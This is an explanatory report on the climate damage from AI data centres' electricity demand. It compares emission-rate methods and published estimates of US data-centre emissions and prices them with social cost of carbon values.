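# Climate damages from AI's electricity demand and the case for tying clean-energy investment to AI growth

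## Why does AI's electricity use raise a welfare question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers. Most data centres draw on public electricity grids, and most grids still burn some coal or gas. Running AI therefore adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and the resulting warming harms people who neither sold the electricity nor used the AI. Some of AI's benefits also reach people who never paid for it, as when a better forecast gives a town an extra day to prepare for a flood. Economists use "welfare" to mean the sum of such gains and losses across everyone affected. A popular proposal to improve welfare is to build clean power stations alongside new data centres, so that wind, solar or nuclear capacity grows with AI. The value of doing so is hard to work out because clean power can change how much AI is built as well as what it runs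 on.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate cited by Tech Monitor. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, up 17% from 2024. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Total world demand grew by only 3% that year.

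In spring 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the figure slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies that governments have adopted or put forward. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study by the energy research firm BloombergNEF commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, projects a steeper rise over a longer period, with data centres using 2,354 TWh by 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. BloombergNEF calls this a quadrupling, which implies a starting point near 590 TWh. The IEA's count for 2025 is a good deal lower,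 so the two organisations differ either in their starting year or in what they count.

Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand also varies widely between countries. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes that the IEA attributes only about 9% of growth in world electricity demand over the next five years to data centres. In the United States the share could be as much as half, because companies are building most of the new data centres there and other American demand is growing slowly.

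Forecasts of US data centres' electricity demand have risen quickly. In late 2025, Ginelle Greene-Dewasmes's *How AI can accelerate the energy transition, rather than compete with it*, written for the World Economic Forum, put data centres' share of US electricity in 2035 at 8.6%. By July 2026, a research firm was forecasting 194 gigawatts of demand in 2035, up 83% from the roughly 106 gigawatts it had forecast seven months earlier, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

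Forecasts of data-centre electricity demand could also be too high. The energy researchers Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that data-centre electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew more slowly, and hardly grew from 2010 to 2018, because engineers focused on efficiency. Estimates also depend on the method used. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory works from equipment shipments and assumptions about how hard the machines run, and the IEA extends that approach to the whole world. The Electric Power Research Institute instead starts from construction projects, including ones that companies have only announced, and assumes a completion rate. Announced demand can be unreliable. BloombergNEF found that when an Ohio utility began to require financial commitments from large customers, its queue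 of prospective demand fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13.

Efficiency is improving again. According to the IEA, the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. So far, growth in use has outweighed the efficiency savings.

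### How much of that is AI

Data centres also handle search, social media, online shopping and ordinary business computing, and nobody meters AI separately. Koomey and Masanet trace the most often quoted figure for AI's share, 15%, to an IEA estimate of the electricity used in 2024 by "accelerated servers", machines with specialised chips that mostly run AI. Fifteen percent of the 415 TWh total is about 62 TWh.

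That figure is now out of date. The 2025 base case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that electricity use would grow by 30% a year for accelerated servers, against 9% for conventional ones. The market research firm Gartner estimates that AI-optimised servers will account for 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026, up from roughly 20% in 2025, and for close to half by 2030, as Tom's Hardware reported. Gartner counts cooling separately, so including AI's portion of the cooling load would raise its share.

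Estimates based on chips are higher still. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated in 2025 that AI might reach 49% of data-centre consumption during that year, or 23 gigawatts. A full year at 23 gigawatts would use about 200 TWh, or 41% of the total that the IEA later published for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, after multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. This estimate measures capacity. Some of those chips were probably not yet in use, and working chips do not always run at their rated power.

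A third is a reasonable working estimate of AI's share of data-centre electricity use in 2026, though the true share could be considerably higher. It is clearer that the share is growing, since the IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030 while total data-centre consumption doubles.

### The cost that is missing from the bill

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it pays $60 per megawatt-hour, its annual bill is about $53 million. If the power comes from a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, supplying it releases about 350,000 tonnes a year. The bill covers the fuel, the plant, the wires and the staff, but none of the harm from those emissions. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes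 it. Here, those people might be farmers who lose crops to heat thirty years from now, in a country with no data centres.

Economists express this harm in money using the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the worldwide damage caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Present value adds up harm over many future years, giving less weight to harm that comes later. Published estimates vary enormously, but this example uses a round $100 a tonne to keep the arithmetic easy. At that value, the data centre's emissions cause $35 million of damage a year, or $40 for every megawatt-hour of electricity, for which it pays $60.

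The textbook remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The government charges the emitter for the damage, here $100 a tonne. If the gas plant passes on the whole charge, the data centre now pays $100 per megawatt-hour. The operator then drops a computing job worth $70 per megawatt-hour, which it would have run before the tax at a net loss to the world of $30. A job worth $500 still goes ahead, as it should on this reasoning, because its value exceeds the full cost. The tax also gives the operator a new reason to sign with a wind farm that sells power at $80. Some places already impose part of this charge. The European Union, for example, requires power plants to buy allowances for their emissions. Elsewhere the operator may face no carbon price.

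Moving the data centre from gas to wind is an example of mitigation, which means limiting warming by reducing emissions. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a given amount of warming, for example through better flood warnings. AI may contribute to both. If the 100-megawatt data centre trains a model that improves flood warnings worldwide, its emissions add to warming, but the model reduces the harm that warming does. Many of the people who get the warnings pay the operator nothing. A carbon tax would charge the operator for the external harm of its emissions without paying it for the external benefit of the warnings.

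### What clean power does to the amount of AI

If 50 megawatts of clean supply is added beside the same data centre and the operator leaves the site as it is, the clean supply replaces half the gas and emissions fall by half. We can call this the composition effect, because the mix of power changes while the amount of AI stays the same. For simplicity, this example ignores the variation in wind and solar output.

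The operator might prefer to add 50 megawatts of servers. The gas plant then burns as much gas as before, and the site produces 50% more AI. Or the new supply might make the location so attractive that the operator doubles the site to 200 megawatts, with gas supplying 150. Emissions are then 50% higher than before the clean power arrived. The scale effect is the rise in AI capability and electricity demand that extra clean capacity causes, and in this last case it outweighs the composition effect.

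The best outcome depends on more than emissions. If AI expands without raising emissions, the expansion is a gain as long as its benefits outweigh its other drawbacks. Higher emissions add climate damage, which must be weighed against whatever the AI does for people, including any help with adapting to climate change. Gui and Dai modeled this trade-off formally in 2026. AI also affects energy demand indirectly. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. Koomey and Masanet think it is impossible to know in advance whether AI will raise or lower total energy use in the long run.

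The size of the scale effect depends on what limits AI's growth. Where the limit is power, clean supply that arrives early should lead to more AI. American developers are planning their own gas plants because the grid takes too long to connect them, and the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Companies willing to pay for that evidently care more about getting power soon than getting it cheaply, so a clean project that only makes power slightly cheaper may have little effect on how much AI they build. Chips can also limit growth. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027, and during the shortage extra electricity cannot add much AI.

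Growth in electricity use can also be mistaken for a scale effect. Koomey and Masanet argue that AI's consumption is rising because a new technology is spreading, and that it would be rising even without efficiency gains. They disagree with commentators who attribute the rise to the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it overall. Similarly, a data centre that expands after a solar farm opens nearby might have expanded anyway, using power from gas.

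### Two popular views of AI and the energy transition

Some argue that AI will help pay for the clean transition, because technology companies are rich, need a lot of power, and in many cases have promised to buy clean power. In 2025 they signed around 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables, long-term contracts that help developers finance wind and solar farms, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Conditional agreements between data-centre operators and small nuclear reactor projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by the spring of 2026. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, describes AI as an "energy taker" that is also becoming an "energy maker". Greene-Dewasmes likewise expects early purchases to prove that new technologies work commercially, but worries that the capacity will serve only data centres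 and that smaller buyers will be priced out. However, the reactors under conditional agreements may never be built, and the technology companies' large share of renewable contracts does not prove that the wind and solar farms would not have been built without them.

The opposing view is that AI will prolong the use of fossil fuels. In the IEA projections that Kitson reported, gas supplies around 60% of the electricity for US data centres by 2030 and coal supplies nearly half of it for AI data centres in China, although renewables meet about 70% of the demand in the European Union. Greene-Dewasmes points to US utilities that are delaying the retirement of fossil plants and building new gas ones. BloombergNEF worries most that on-site gas plants will keep running long after the grid connection arrives. Developers describe many of them as temporary, but owners may find it profitable to keep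 them open. It is uncertain how many of these plants will be built. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects the IEA tracks have begun clearing land or building, and the agency expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of such capacity to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A single data centre can also fit both views. BloombergNEF expects Ireland's connection rules to stimulate investment in gas, but the rules also require developers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

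## How much carbon dioxide does a new data centre add?

A public grid mixes electricity from gas, coal, nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants, so nobody can trace a kilowatt-hour from one plant to a particular data centre. To estimate a data centre's emissions, researchers need a rule for linking it to power plants. Three rules are in common use, and they can give very different estimates for the same data centre.

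### Average and marginal emission rates

The average emission rate is a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. A grid that generates 100 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in a year and emits 37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide has an average rate of 0.37 tonnes per MWh, and that rate is applied to every customer's electricity use. The customers' shares add up to the power plants' total emissions, so the average rate is a sensible basis for company reports and national inventories. But it is a poor guide to how much emissions would change if one customer joined or left the grid.

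Economists estimate the carbon dioxide a new data centre adds using a marginal emission rate, the emissions added by one more MWh of demand. Grid operators generally start with the plants that are cheapest to run. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost very little to run once built, so they usually produce as much as they can with or without a new data centre. The extra electricity has to come from a plant with output to spare, which usually burns gas or coal. The short-run marginal rate measures the emissions from this response, assuming the set of power plants stays the same.

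Suppose nuclear plants supply 60% of a grid's electricity, and gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh supply the rest. The average rate is 0.16 tonnes per MWh, but the marginal rate is 0.4, because only the gas plants can produce more. The marginal rate can also be lower than the average. On a grid where coal plants run around the clock and gas plants handle changes in demand, an extra MWh comes from gas, so the coal raises the average rate but not the marginal one. On a windy night, when some turbines stand idle for lack of demand, the marginal rate can fall to zero.

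A data centre may operate for decades, and in that time companies will open some power plants and close others, partly in response to demand. The long-run marginal rate includes those decisions. It could be far below the short-run rate if the new demand leads a developer to build a wind farm, or far above it if the demand leads a utility to keep an old coal plant open. Where a binding cap limits the power sector's total emissions, new demand may not increase them. In principle, the long-run rate is the right one for deciding whether to build a data centre. But calculating it requires forecasting fuel prices, policy and construction years ahead, so estimates are much less certain than those of the short-run rate.

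A 100-megawatt data centre that runs at 80% of its capacity on average uses 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 700,000 MWh, a year. US electricity generation emitted an average of about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2023, according to Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. At that rate, the data centre's share is about 260,000 tonnes a year. It adds 280,000 tonnes if a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh meets the whole load, or 700,000 tonnes if a coal plant emitting one tonne per MWh does.

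The first two results are close only because coal and clean plants happen to offset each other in the American average. On the grid with 60% nuclear power, the average rate would give about 110,000 tonnes, but the gas plants would still emit an extra 280,000 tonnes.

### What existing American data centres have added

*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by the economists Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), gives the most detailed short-run estimate for the United States. They modelled the country's coal, gas and oil generating units, of which 3,368 were active in 2025, and calculated each unit's running cost from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and any pollution permits. For every hour from January 2021 to September 2025, in each of 22 mainland regions, the model finds the cheapest set of available units that can meet the demand left over after wind, solar,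 hydroelectric and nuclear output. Kay and colleagues ran it once with actual demand and again with the data centres' demand subtracted. The difference in emissions between the two runs is their estimate of what the data centres added.

It was hard to know how much electricity demand to subtract, because about a third of data centres do not publish their power capacity and none publish how much of it they use. The economists estimated the missing capacities from each site's age and characteristics, and used four scenarios for utilisation. The highest assumes that every data centre draws its full capacity in every hour. The two middle scenarios use utilisation rates reported by the industry; one spreads part of the demand evenly over the day, and the other concentrates it in business hours. The lowest halves the middle estimate.

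In these scenarios, data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a month by 2025, or roughly 60 to 190 million tonnes a year. A rough check suggests the middle of the range is believable. The IEA estimates that US data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. If gas plants supplied all of it at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, emissions would be 80 million tonnes, and if coal plants supplied half, they would be 140 million. The top of the range assumes that every data centre runs at full capacity, which Kay and colleagues consider highly unlikely.

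The fuel that meets the extra demand varies by region. It is almost entirely natural gas in New England and California, but coal is important in much of the upper Midwest. The 100-megawatt data centre would therefore add about 280,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year near Boston, and about 490,000 in a region where coal and gas plants shared the extra load equally.

Some features of the model could bias the total. It holds electricity trade between regions at its historical level, so a data centre in Virginia always gets its extra power from plants in its own region, even if a neighbouring region has cheaper plants sitting idle. This could push the emissions estimate either way, depending on which fuels the neighbouring plants burn. The model also leaves out plants' start-up costs and the limits on how fast they can change output. Its simulated output for individual generating units matches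 their real output fairly well over a year (a correlation of 0.86) but less well hour by hour (0.63), partly because it assigns unplanned breakdowns at random.

Kay and colleagues' treatment of clean power matters more for estimating the emissions that data centres cause. They hold wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear output at its observed level in both runs, so removing the data centres removes only fossil generation. The estimate is too high if technology companies' contracts paid for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, and too low if data-centre demand kept coal plants open that would otherwise have closed.

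Kay and colleagues also ran the model forward to 2028, using the plant openings and closures that power companies have already announced. In their middle scenarios, which assume that 40% of planned data-centre capacity is never built or supplies its own power, data centres add more than 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a month by 2028. If every announced project opened on time and ran without pause, they would add 45 to 50 million tonnes a month, but the grid would not have enough generating capacity in many hours. The forecasts assume that data-centre demand does not lead to extra power plants, which the economists justify by noting that new plants wait more than five years for a grid connection.

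### What changes when power plants can open and close

Over a decade, new plants have time to get through that queue. In *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026) combined plans for American data centres with regional supply curves, which rank power plants by cost. They predict that existing gas plants will meet most of the new demand, because the country's fossil-fuel plants have considerable spare capacity. Their data cover 420 planned developments with about 113 gigawatts of capacity by 2035, according to *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), an article from HEC Paris, Darmouni's business school. The article values the damage from the added emissions at about $80 billion a year. At the $200 a tonne it uses, that implies roughly 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about what 113 gigawatts of gas plants would emit running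 at full capacity all year.

Building new plants to meet all of this demand would cost about $300 billion with gas, or $800 billion with renewables and storage. In the model, the choice has little effect on average electricity prices but a large effect on emissions. The long-run marginal emissions rate could therefore be near zero or near that of a gas plant, depending on what companies build. The planned locations suggest gas. Counties with announced projects have more than five times as much gas capacity as other counties, while their wind and solar resources are not significantly better. The model uses annual totals rather than simulating individual hours, so it cannot show how much gas a mostly renewable system would still burn on a windless night.

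The accounting is simpler when an operator builds its own gas plant, because the plant's emissions are the data centre's. Kay and colleagues leave such plants out of their totals and warn that they often pollute more than plants on the grid. Bloomberg journalists, cited in energy writer Chris Nelder's newsletter *TT#15* (Nelder, 2026), have estimated that 99 proposed on-site gas plants with a total capacity of 126 gigawatts would emit 318 million tonnes a year, about a fifth of what the US power industry emits now. Companies may never build most of these plants. At Bloomberg's ratio of emissions to capacity, the 15 to 27 gigawatts that the IEA expects to be running by 2030 would emit about 40 to 70 million tonnes a year.

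The delayed plant retirements that Greene-Dewasmes reported can raise the long-run rate above even that of a coal plant. If the 100-megawatt data centre leads a utility to keep a 500-megawatt coal plant running at half capacity, the plant generates about 2.2 million MWh a year and emits 2.2 million tonnes. The data centre uses only 0.7 million MWh. The other 1.5 million go to customwhom gas plants would otherwise have supplied, emitting 0.6 million tonnes. Keeping the coal plant therefore adds 1.6 million tonnes a year, or 2.3 tonnes for every MWh the data centre uses. In practice, showing that one data centre caused a delay is difficult, since a utility also considers other new demand, fuel prices and government policy.

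Data centres can also push up the price of electricity. When they do, other users cut back, and the fall in their emissions offsets part of the increase from data centres. Kay and colleagues note that in 2025, Bogmans and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected AI's effects on electricity prices and emissions. They used a general equilibrium model of many countries, which follows price changes through whole economies.

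AI's electricity use is also uncertain over such a long period. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy, energy supply and emissions. It calculates electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing by the energy needed per unit. If the energy per unit stays constant, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when they account for a tenth of the country's electricity. The paper does not convert this into emissions. At the 2023 US average emissions rate, generating 830 TWh would emit about 310 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but a cleaner grid would emit far less.

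Efficiency gains reduce these totals. In the fastest case, where computing performance doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity use falls so low that Kim and colleagues treat the result as a stress test. With slower gains, electricity use can still rise if demand for AI grows quickly with people's incomes. Raising the assumed income elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to income, from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Changing the assumed response to prices alters it by at most 5%. These elasticities are assumptions, some borrowed from research on internet services, so the results are weak evidence about how AI companies would react to higher electricity prices. The starting point is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues had to double the energy per unit of computing that they derived from earlier research to make their totals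 match observed electricity use.

### Why the published totals differ

A Harvard study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres emitted 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between May 2024 and April 2025, with a range of 21 to 31 million. The central estimate is about as much as Denmark emits. Dominici, the study's senior author, describes the work in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026). Her team checked each site against satellite images, estimated its electricity use from its capacity, and assumed that its power came from the average mix of plants in its region. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (WGAU, 2026) gives the central estimate of electricity use as 82 TWh and reports that several outside experts found the conclusions realistic.

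Earlier versions of the study gave much higher totals for the same 403 sites. A February draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), had 52 million tonnes, and the June preprint by Guidi and colleagues had 45 million. Much of that reduction came from assuming that the sites use 58% of their capacity on average, down from 66%. The later fall from 45 million to the published 25.7 million must come from a lower emission rate, because the electricity estimate stayed at 82 TWh. The preprint used 0.545 tonnes per MWh, 48% above the US average, while the published total works out at 0.31 tonnes per MWh, which is below the average.

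The lower rate fits the fuel mix much better. In both versions, gas supplies about 38% of the electricity and coal 15%, which would produce about 0.3 tonnes per MWh at typical emission rates for such plants. The preprint describes its rate for PJM, the grid that serves most of Virginia's data centres, as a "combustion" intensity, so it may have divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone. The correction also reverses a finding that had made data centres look unusually carbon-intensive. The preprint placed 90% of their demand in regions with above-average emission rates, but the share is about a quarter in Dominici's account of the published study.

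The highest Harvard scenario is half the Dallas Fed's lowest estimate, mostly because it covers fewer data centres. The Harvard team started with 675 large sites and had usable data for 403, whereas Kay and colleagues included data centres of every size. Applying Harvard's rate of 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour to the IEA's 200 TWh for all US data centres would raise the total from 25.7 to about 63 million tonnes. Using a gas plant's rate instead of the average would raise it to 80 million, and any coal would take it higher. Guidi and colleagues themselves recommend marginal methods for deciding where and when to run a new data centre. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) has a still narrower scope, covering only AI servers in the United States. It projects that they will add emissions equivalent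 to 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including other greenhouse gases.

The largest American figure is for data centres in the project pipeline, which Nelder writes could add as much as 662 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, or 45% of the US power industry's current emissions. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh supplied the power, data centres would have to use about 1,650 TWh a year to reach that total. This is more than a third of current US electricity use, and well above the roughly 1,000 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide in 2030. The figure is best read as the potential emissions of everything developers have proposed. A forecast should be considerably lower, because developers often propose the same data centre in several places while they look for power.

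| Estimate for the United States | What it covers | Emissions counted | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominici | 403 large data centres, 2024–25 | Average share of regional grid | 21–31 |
| Kay and colleagues | Data centres of all sizes, 2025 | Extra output from existing fossil plants | 60–190 |
| Kay and colleagues, middle scenarios | Existing sites and 60% of planned capacity, 2028 | Extra output from existing and announced fossil plants | Over 240 |
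| HEC Paris | 420 planned developments, 2035 | Extra output, mostly from existing gas plants | About 400 |
| Bloomberg, in Nelder | 99 proposed on-site gas plants | The plants' own emissions | 318 |
| Nelder | Data centres in the project pipeline | Potential added greenhouse gases | Up to 662 |

Location has a large effect on a single data centre's emissions but little effect on the national trend. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, attributes about 97% of the projected growth in US data-centre emissions between 2024 and 2030 to higher electricity use and the other 3% to shifts in where companies build.

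Projections of data centres' worldwide emissions depend heavily on how quickly grids become cleaner. *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), a news story about a United Nations University report, gives 399 million tonnes from 935 TWh in 2030. WABE's copy of the story gives the report's 2025 figures as 189 million tonnes and 448 TWh. Both years work out at about 0.42 tonnes per MWh, so the projection includes almost no improvement in the electricity supply. The IEA expects some improvement, since Kitson reported that its latest outlook has data-centre emissions rising by 70% by 2030 while electricity use roughly doubles. A 70% rise from the United Nations University's 2025 figure would give about 320 million tonnes, 80 million fewer than the university projects. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, by the German research institute Öko-Institut, gives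 a similar figure for 2025, at least 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but projects growth to as much as 529 million. It counts emissions from the grids that physically supply data centres, regardless of any clean power their owners have bought on paper.

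## What is the damage from that pollution worth in money?

Climate damage in dollars is the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted multiplied by the social cost of carbon, which is the damage each tonne does. Economists disagree widely about that cost. Published values run from about $50 a tonne to more than $1,000, so the same emissions from American data centres could be doing anywhere from $5 billion to $100 billion of climate damage a year. Fossil-fuel plants also emit pollutants that shorten the lives of people living downwind, and that harm needs a separate calculation.

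### How economists price a tonne

To estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, economists start with a forecast of the world's population, income and emissions, then add one tonne to a single year's emissions and work out what changes. The extra tonne warms the planet by a little under half a trillionth of a degree Celsius, and most of that warming lasts for centuries. Suppose each degree of warming costs the world 2% of its output every year. World output is roughly $110 trillion, so one degree would cost $2.2 trillion a year, and the extra tonne's share is about $1 a year.

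The economist then discounts the future damage. The usual reasons are that people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and that money invested today earns a return. A dollar of damage a century from now counts as 5 cents today at a discount rate of 3%, and as 14 cents at 2%.

If the $1 of annual damage grows by 1% a year along with the world economy, its present value is $1 divided by the difference between the discount rate and that growth rate. At a 3% discount rate, that is $1 divided by 0.02, so the tonne costs $50. At 2% it costs $100. The result also depends on the damage function, which is the assumed relationship between warming and economic loss. This example assumes that losses rise in a straight line with warming, but in most models each further degree does more harm than the last.

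| Assumed loss per degree of warming | 3% discount rate | 2% discount rate | 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| 4% of world output | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| 12% of world output | $300 | $600 | $1,200 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed the same steps in far more detail in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The agency combined thousands of possible paths for population, income and emissions with a simple climate model, then estimated the cost of the resulting warming with three damage functions. Two add up losses sector by sector, one for regions within countries and the other for whole countries. The third pools the results of earlier studies. EPA ran each function with starting discount rates of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, then averaged the results across the three functions.

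*EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists averages of $340, $190 and $120 respectively for a tonne emitted in 2020. The choice of discount rate matters much more than the choice among EPA's three damage functions, which give values within about 20% of each other at any one rate. The central value rises to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $310 for one emitted in 2050. EPA expects all these figures to be too low because any kind of damage the models leave out counts as zero.

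### From $51 to more than $1,000

The $51 figure that still appears in many studies is an interim value that a working group of federal agencies published in 2021, using a 3% discount rate. Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions* attributes the increase from $51 to $190 largely to EPA's lower discount rate and to better science.

The best-known academic model, DICE, gives values nearer the bottom of the range. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, report a "major increase" in the estimated social cost of carbon over earlier versions of the model. But DICE-2023 still estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $50 to $70, depending on the climate policy assumed. Its discount rate is well above EPA's 2%, which lowers the estimate.

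Some newer estimates based on macroeconomic data are far higher. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its own hot and cool years. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) instead measured how output changed after unusually warm years for the whole planet, which bring more extreme weather in many places at once. It estimated that one degree of global warming lowers world output by 12%, which gave a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne. However, the world has only one average temperature a year, so the estimate rests on a few decades of observations, and a warm year may coincide with an unrelated recession. People may also adapt better to gradual warming than to a sudden hot year. The result is a good reason to suspect that $190 is too low, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace that figure.

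US federal agencies no longer share a value for the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law requires them to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and normally count only harm inside the United States. Under an earlier administration, a similar restriction cut the value to about a seventh of the global figure.

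Clark argues that uncertainty about the right discount rate, future economic growth and other factors is so large that a dollar figure would mislead the public. The table above shows how large that uncertainty is. But leaving climate damage out of a comparison of costs and benefits in effect values it at zero, which is lower than any of the estimates here. Early in 2026, EPA also rescinded its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, in a rule that American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) called by far the most consequential of its week. Researchers still use both the $51 and $190 estimates.

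### Muller's estimate for American data centres

The most complete estimate of damage from American data centres is in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the economist Nicholas Muller. Muller began with a commercial database of about 2,800 sites operating in the third quarter of 2025. To estimate each site's annual electricity use, he multiplied the power that its computing equipment can use by its power usage effectiveness (the ratio of the whole building's power to the computers' power), the 8,760 hours in a year, and a load factor of 55%. A site with 100 megawatts of equipment and a ratio of 1.3 would use about 630,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. He estimated that all the sites together used 251 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

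That total includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which used 51 TWh. Without them it falls to 200 TWh.

Muller next assigned each site to one of EPA's grid regions and applied the region's average emission rates for carbon dioxide and several other pollutants. He valued the carbon dioxide at about $190 a tonne. For the other pollutants he used AP4, a model that estimates where pollution travels, how many people it kills and what those deaths are worth. The damage came to $24.6 billion a year, with $20.0 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution.

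The damage works out at $98 per MWh, although Muller's main table gives $101. On either figure, a 100-megawatt data centre that uses 700,000 MWh a year causes about $70 million of damage. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per MWh exceeds the average price commercial customers pay. It is highest in Iowa, at $152, and lowest in Oregon, at $66. Virginia and Texas together account for 30% of the national total, mainly because they have so many data centres. Damage per MWh in both states is slightly below the national average.

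At $190 a tonne, Muller's $20.0 billion in greenhouse gas damage corresponds to about 105 million tonnes, or 0.42 tonnes per MWh. This is higher than the 2023 US average of 0.37 and much higher than the 0.31 in the Harvard study that Dominici described. At Harvard's rate, the damage would be about $15 billion. However, the $190 is EPA's value for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. Using EPA's 2025 value of $210, or around $260 at 2025 prices, would raise Muller's greenhouse gas figure to about $27 billion.

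Muller's range is $10 billion to $33 billion. The low end comes from valuing the damage from carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne, and the high end from assuming that data centres run at 75% of capacity. A third test, with a stronger link between air pollution and death, gives $30.7 billion. Because he changes one assumption at a time, the range is narrower than the real uncertainty. Assuming both 75% of capacity and the stronger link between pollution and death would give about $42 billion, even at $190 a tonne.

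Muller also calculated the damage from data centres that companies had planned but not yet opened. They would use another 210 TWh and cause $20.8 billion of damage a year, adding 85% to the current total. Virginia's planned sites account for $6.9 billion, compared with $4.3 billion from its existing sites. Missouri's damage would grow tenfold from a small base. The calculation applies 2025 emission rates to every planned site, so the estimate will be too high if developers cancel projects or the grid becomes cleaner. It could be too low if the new sites rely more on gas plants than the existing ones do.

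### How much the carbon value matters

Muller used average emission rates, while the Dallas Fed economists estimated marginal emissions. Kay and colleagues valued their 5 to 16 million tonnes a month at $51 a tonne, or $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year. At EPA's $190 a tonne, the total would be roughly $11 billion to $37 billion a year. These totals do not include damage from local air pollution.

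| Annual emissions from US data centres | At $51 a tonne | At $190 a tonne | At $1,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominici: 26 million tonnes, 403 large sites | $1.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $26 billion |
| Kay and colleagues, lowest: 60 million tonnes | $3 billion | $11 billion | $60 billion |
| Muller: about 105 million tonnes | $5 billion | $20 billion | $105 billion |
| Kay and colleagues, highest: 190 million tonnes | $10 billion | $37 billion | $190 billion |

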